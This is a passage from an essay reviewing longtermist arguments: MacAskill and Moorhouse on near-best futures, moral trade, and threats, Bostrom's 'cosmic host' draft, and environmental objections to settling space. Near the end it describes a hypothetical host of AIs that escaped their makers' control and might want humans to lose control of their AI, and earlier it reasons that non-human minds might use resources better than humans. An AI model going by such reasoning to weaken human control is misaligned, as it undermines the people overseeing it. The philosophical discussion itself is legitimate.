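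This affects the case for human control. Moorhouse and MacAskill think their argument casts doubt on the common assumption that humans would come to agree with one another after enough reflection, while AIs and aliens would end up somewhere else. Shared human preferences are too vague to pick out one tiny target. If people do converge, it is probably because something about the arguments or experiences themselves leads them to the same view, and that might lead AIs there as well. So either AIs could find the target too, or most humans would miss it.

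That reasoning holds only if the target is tiny. On an easygoing view, humans who disagree about the best kind of bliss could still all produce futures that the others would consider very good, while an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would not produce such a future.

### Trading between moral views

Even if most people never come to care about what is best, a minority might, and it could trade with the rest. Suppose 99% of the reachable galaxies belong to people who want only a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, and the other 1% belong to utilitarians who want to fill every galaxy with joy. If there are 4 billion reachable galaxies, the utilitarians start with 40 million. They could offer the majority something it values more than distant stars, such as resources that are closer or available sooner, and end up with almost all 4 billion. The result resembles Bostrom's proposals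 for a human preserve, except that both sides may be human.

Two groups with different values can sometimes share the same resources. If one cares about bliss and the other about wisdom, they could create minds that have both. Superintelligent AI might also remove many obstacles to such bargains by finding deals quickly and enforcing contracts so that nobody can break them. MacAskill considers this kind of bargaining the most likely route to a near-best future.

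The example works because the majority is easy to satisfy. If it wanted every galaxy for monuments to itself, the utilitarians would probably remain at 40 million. Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile, as when two groups agree that worship matters most but worship different gods. Timing also matters, because people will trade distant galaxies for things they badly want and still lack, but once they are extremely rich, they may have only unlimited wants left.

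Forethought's essay offers a rough guess that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic aims, such people might make up about one in 100 of those whose wants grow in proportion to resources. Trade with people outside that group would help the altruists, but within it they would still be a small minority among rivals who had no reason to sell.

Threats are a worse problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he pays her. Bob loses whether or not he gives in. If people carried out such threats with even a small fraction of the universe's resources, a mostly-great future would be unlikely on most of the views in the table above. On the easygoing view, the future could still be mostly great, provided bad things didn't count for much more than good ones. If someone could prevent all threats, trade would fail only on the linear views.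 Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats in depth, and that researchers have published little on the subject because learning about it can make threats more likely.

Trade could also break down if too few people hold power. If one family owns everything, there may be nobody to bargain for the right moral view. A majority could also ban what a minority values most. In his summary of the essay, Will MacAskill compares such a ban to today's laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might see as banning the best things money can buy.

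People may not reach the target if no one aims at it. Humanity became rich even though most people sought wealth only for themselves, but people who pursue their own good have little reason to create extra happy lives and some reason to create digital servants. Similarly, someone who wants books only to be well read will own fewer than someone who wants as many as possible.

### An estimate of 5–10%

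In an earlier book, MacAskill guessed that a future in which civilisation survives would on average achieve under 1% of its potential. As Forethought's essay reports, some of the arguments above raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after more analysis he settled on 5–10%. He sets aside futures with suffering on an astronomical scale, an exclusion he calls a big caveat. The estimate is an average, so it could reflect a 7% chance of the best future and a 93% chance of one worth almost nothing, rather than a likely mediocre future.

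If civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving and the future is worth 10% on average if it does, the expected value is 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.10, while increasing the average to 30% would raise it to 0.24. This is why Moorhouse and MacAskill think there is more to gain from improving the futures in which civilisation survives.

The linear formula set v(H), the value that human values produce per unit of resources, at 1 for convenience. MacAskill's estimate covers every future in which civilisation survives, including some run by AIs, but if it is even roughly right for those run by humans, v(H) is closer to 0.07. Other minds that produced a tenth of the possible value per unit would then do better than humans, and giving humans a larger share of resources would make the future worse.

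Several critics doubt that anyone can make such estimates. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that people can't know today what they will only discover tomorrow. Any ranking of possible futures has to assume what people will learn and come to value. This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 5–10%, but also an equally good reason to distrust certainty that common-sense utopia is close to the best. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* adds that moral trade matters only if most people lack the right values but the minority who have them hold considerable power, a combination it suggests may be unlikely.

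In the 2026 discussion, Moorhouse acknowledged that the measure can make a good future sound barren. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one could still hold far more joy and freedom than humanity has ever known. Another participant asked why people should aim for an ideal future they will probably miss when they could steadily improve the world they have. He cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who pointed out that the nearest improvement may lead away from the ideal. Moorhouse answered that asking whether an action makes a great future more likely is only a rule of thumb. He hoped that the same actions, such as preventing a few people from taking all the power, would usually serve both aims.

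He also described a disagreement that the essays had left in the background. Some people hold what he calls a "humanity forever" view, that a great future must have recognisably human values. Others, like Faggella, expect a great future to differ radically from the present, perhaps with other minds in charge. Moorhouse thought the two sides might be able to compromise. One compromise would be to reserve a secure place for humans, but this would satisfy the first side only if they didn't need human values to guide everything else.

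### Leaving most of the cosmos alone

On some views, the unused stars in common-sense utopia are its best feature. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that from certain environmentalist or suffering-focused perspectives, settling other star systems would be a moral catastrophe however people divided them, and the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable universe as a permanent nature preserve.

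The environmental argument extends a familiar one about wilderness. Baum and Owe report that some philosophers value natural processes even where nothing lives, since those processes created everything, including life on Earth. Others think it would be presumptuous to impose one planet's values on all the rest. Baum and Owe are sceptical. They think it would be good to turn dead planets into something like the Earth, since nearly everyone would consider it terrible to turn the Earth into a dead planet. A defender of the environmental argument could reply that destroying life differs from declining to create it, just as killing a person differs from not having a child.

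The suffering-focused argument holds whether or not rocks have value. Even a kind and careful civilisation would probably have some accidents, cruelty and failed experiments. If humans filled 400 billion billion stars and one part in a billion of what they created was misery, there would be as much misery as 400 billion star systems could hold. A niche around one star with the same proportion of misery would hold a billionth of a star system's worth. Someone who gives suffering overwhelming weight should therefore prefer the niche, and should think the outcome worse the more of the universe humans fill. The same reasoning seems to favour having no humans at all, which many people would take as an objection to it.

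Both arguments are about whether the galaxies are settled, not who controls them. To keep the galaxies empty, someone would have to stop everyone else from settling them, perhaps for billions of years, so a human civilisation might have to control almost everything just to leave it unused. If humans stayed at home and other minds settled the galaxies, the wilderness would disappear anyway, and the amount of suffering would depend on what those minds were like. The arguments therefore support a human niche much more clearly if the rest of the universe stays empty than if posthumans settle it.

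Trade could help a little. An environmentalist who cares most about the Earth and a few beautiful nebulae is easy to satisfy. But one who wants most of the cosmos left untouched directly opposes a utilitarian who wants to fill it, since both want nearly all of the same galaxies.

### The cosmic host

All of these views treat the reachable universe as something for humans, or minds that humans make, to use as they choose. Bostrom's draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) questions this. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more beings whose preferences and agreements prevail on the largest scale. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. He considers this likely because it could be true in several independent ways. For instance, the universe may be infinite and so contain infinitely many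 advanced civilisations.

Such beings might have norms, as clubs and countries do. They could arrive at these norms by meeting, or by each working out what the others would do and adjusting to it. Bostrom gives several reasons to respect them. These beings might treat us better if we did, and they might know more about right and wrong than we do, as a young species with a troubled history. Good manners might also require it, just as a passenger who shares a sleeping compartment with people who all want the window open should perhaps leave it open, even if he is strong enough to close it.

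Bostrom therefore suggests that it may be "objectionable and unwise" to insist that human norms prevail at any cost. He compares this to the arrogance of someone who thinks his strong convictions entitle him to ignore everyone else's rules. He thinks humans should instead aim to build superintelligence that is a good cosmic citizen, meaning that it is cooperative and modest and respects the host's norms. A good citizen might be free to use some of its resources for its own purposes, but it would not be up to humans to decide how much. The host might give equal weight to each civilisation, each person or each unit of energy, and Bostrom thinks we shouldn't simply pick the rule we like best.

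By this standard, it could be a kind of trespass for humans to run the entire universe, even if they ran it well. Taking a modest share would be less likely to offend. Bostrom also thinks humans would be easy to accommodate, because most would prefer one guaranteed galaxy to a 1% chance of a hundred. This is close to the opposite of what Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude about most moral views, but they are assessing which theories are plausible rather than what people seem to want.

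The comparison with the railway carriage is weaker than it looks, because the other passengers have said what they want and nobody has heard from the host. Bostrom admits that the host's norms might simply reflect the wishes of the most powerful. He also considers a host made up mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control and share one goal. Such a host might prefer humans to lose control of their AI too. It is hard to see why obeying it would be right, though it might be prudent.

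The uncertainty gives people a reason to avoid decisions they can't reverse. Bostrom suggests they could keep resources available until they hear from the host or come closer to understanding what it understands. That would require humans, or successors they trust, to hold a great deal of the universe for a long time without using it for themselves. He warns that this would work only if those holding the resources were still willing to give them up.
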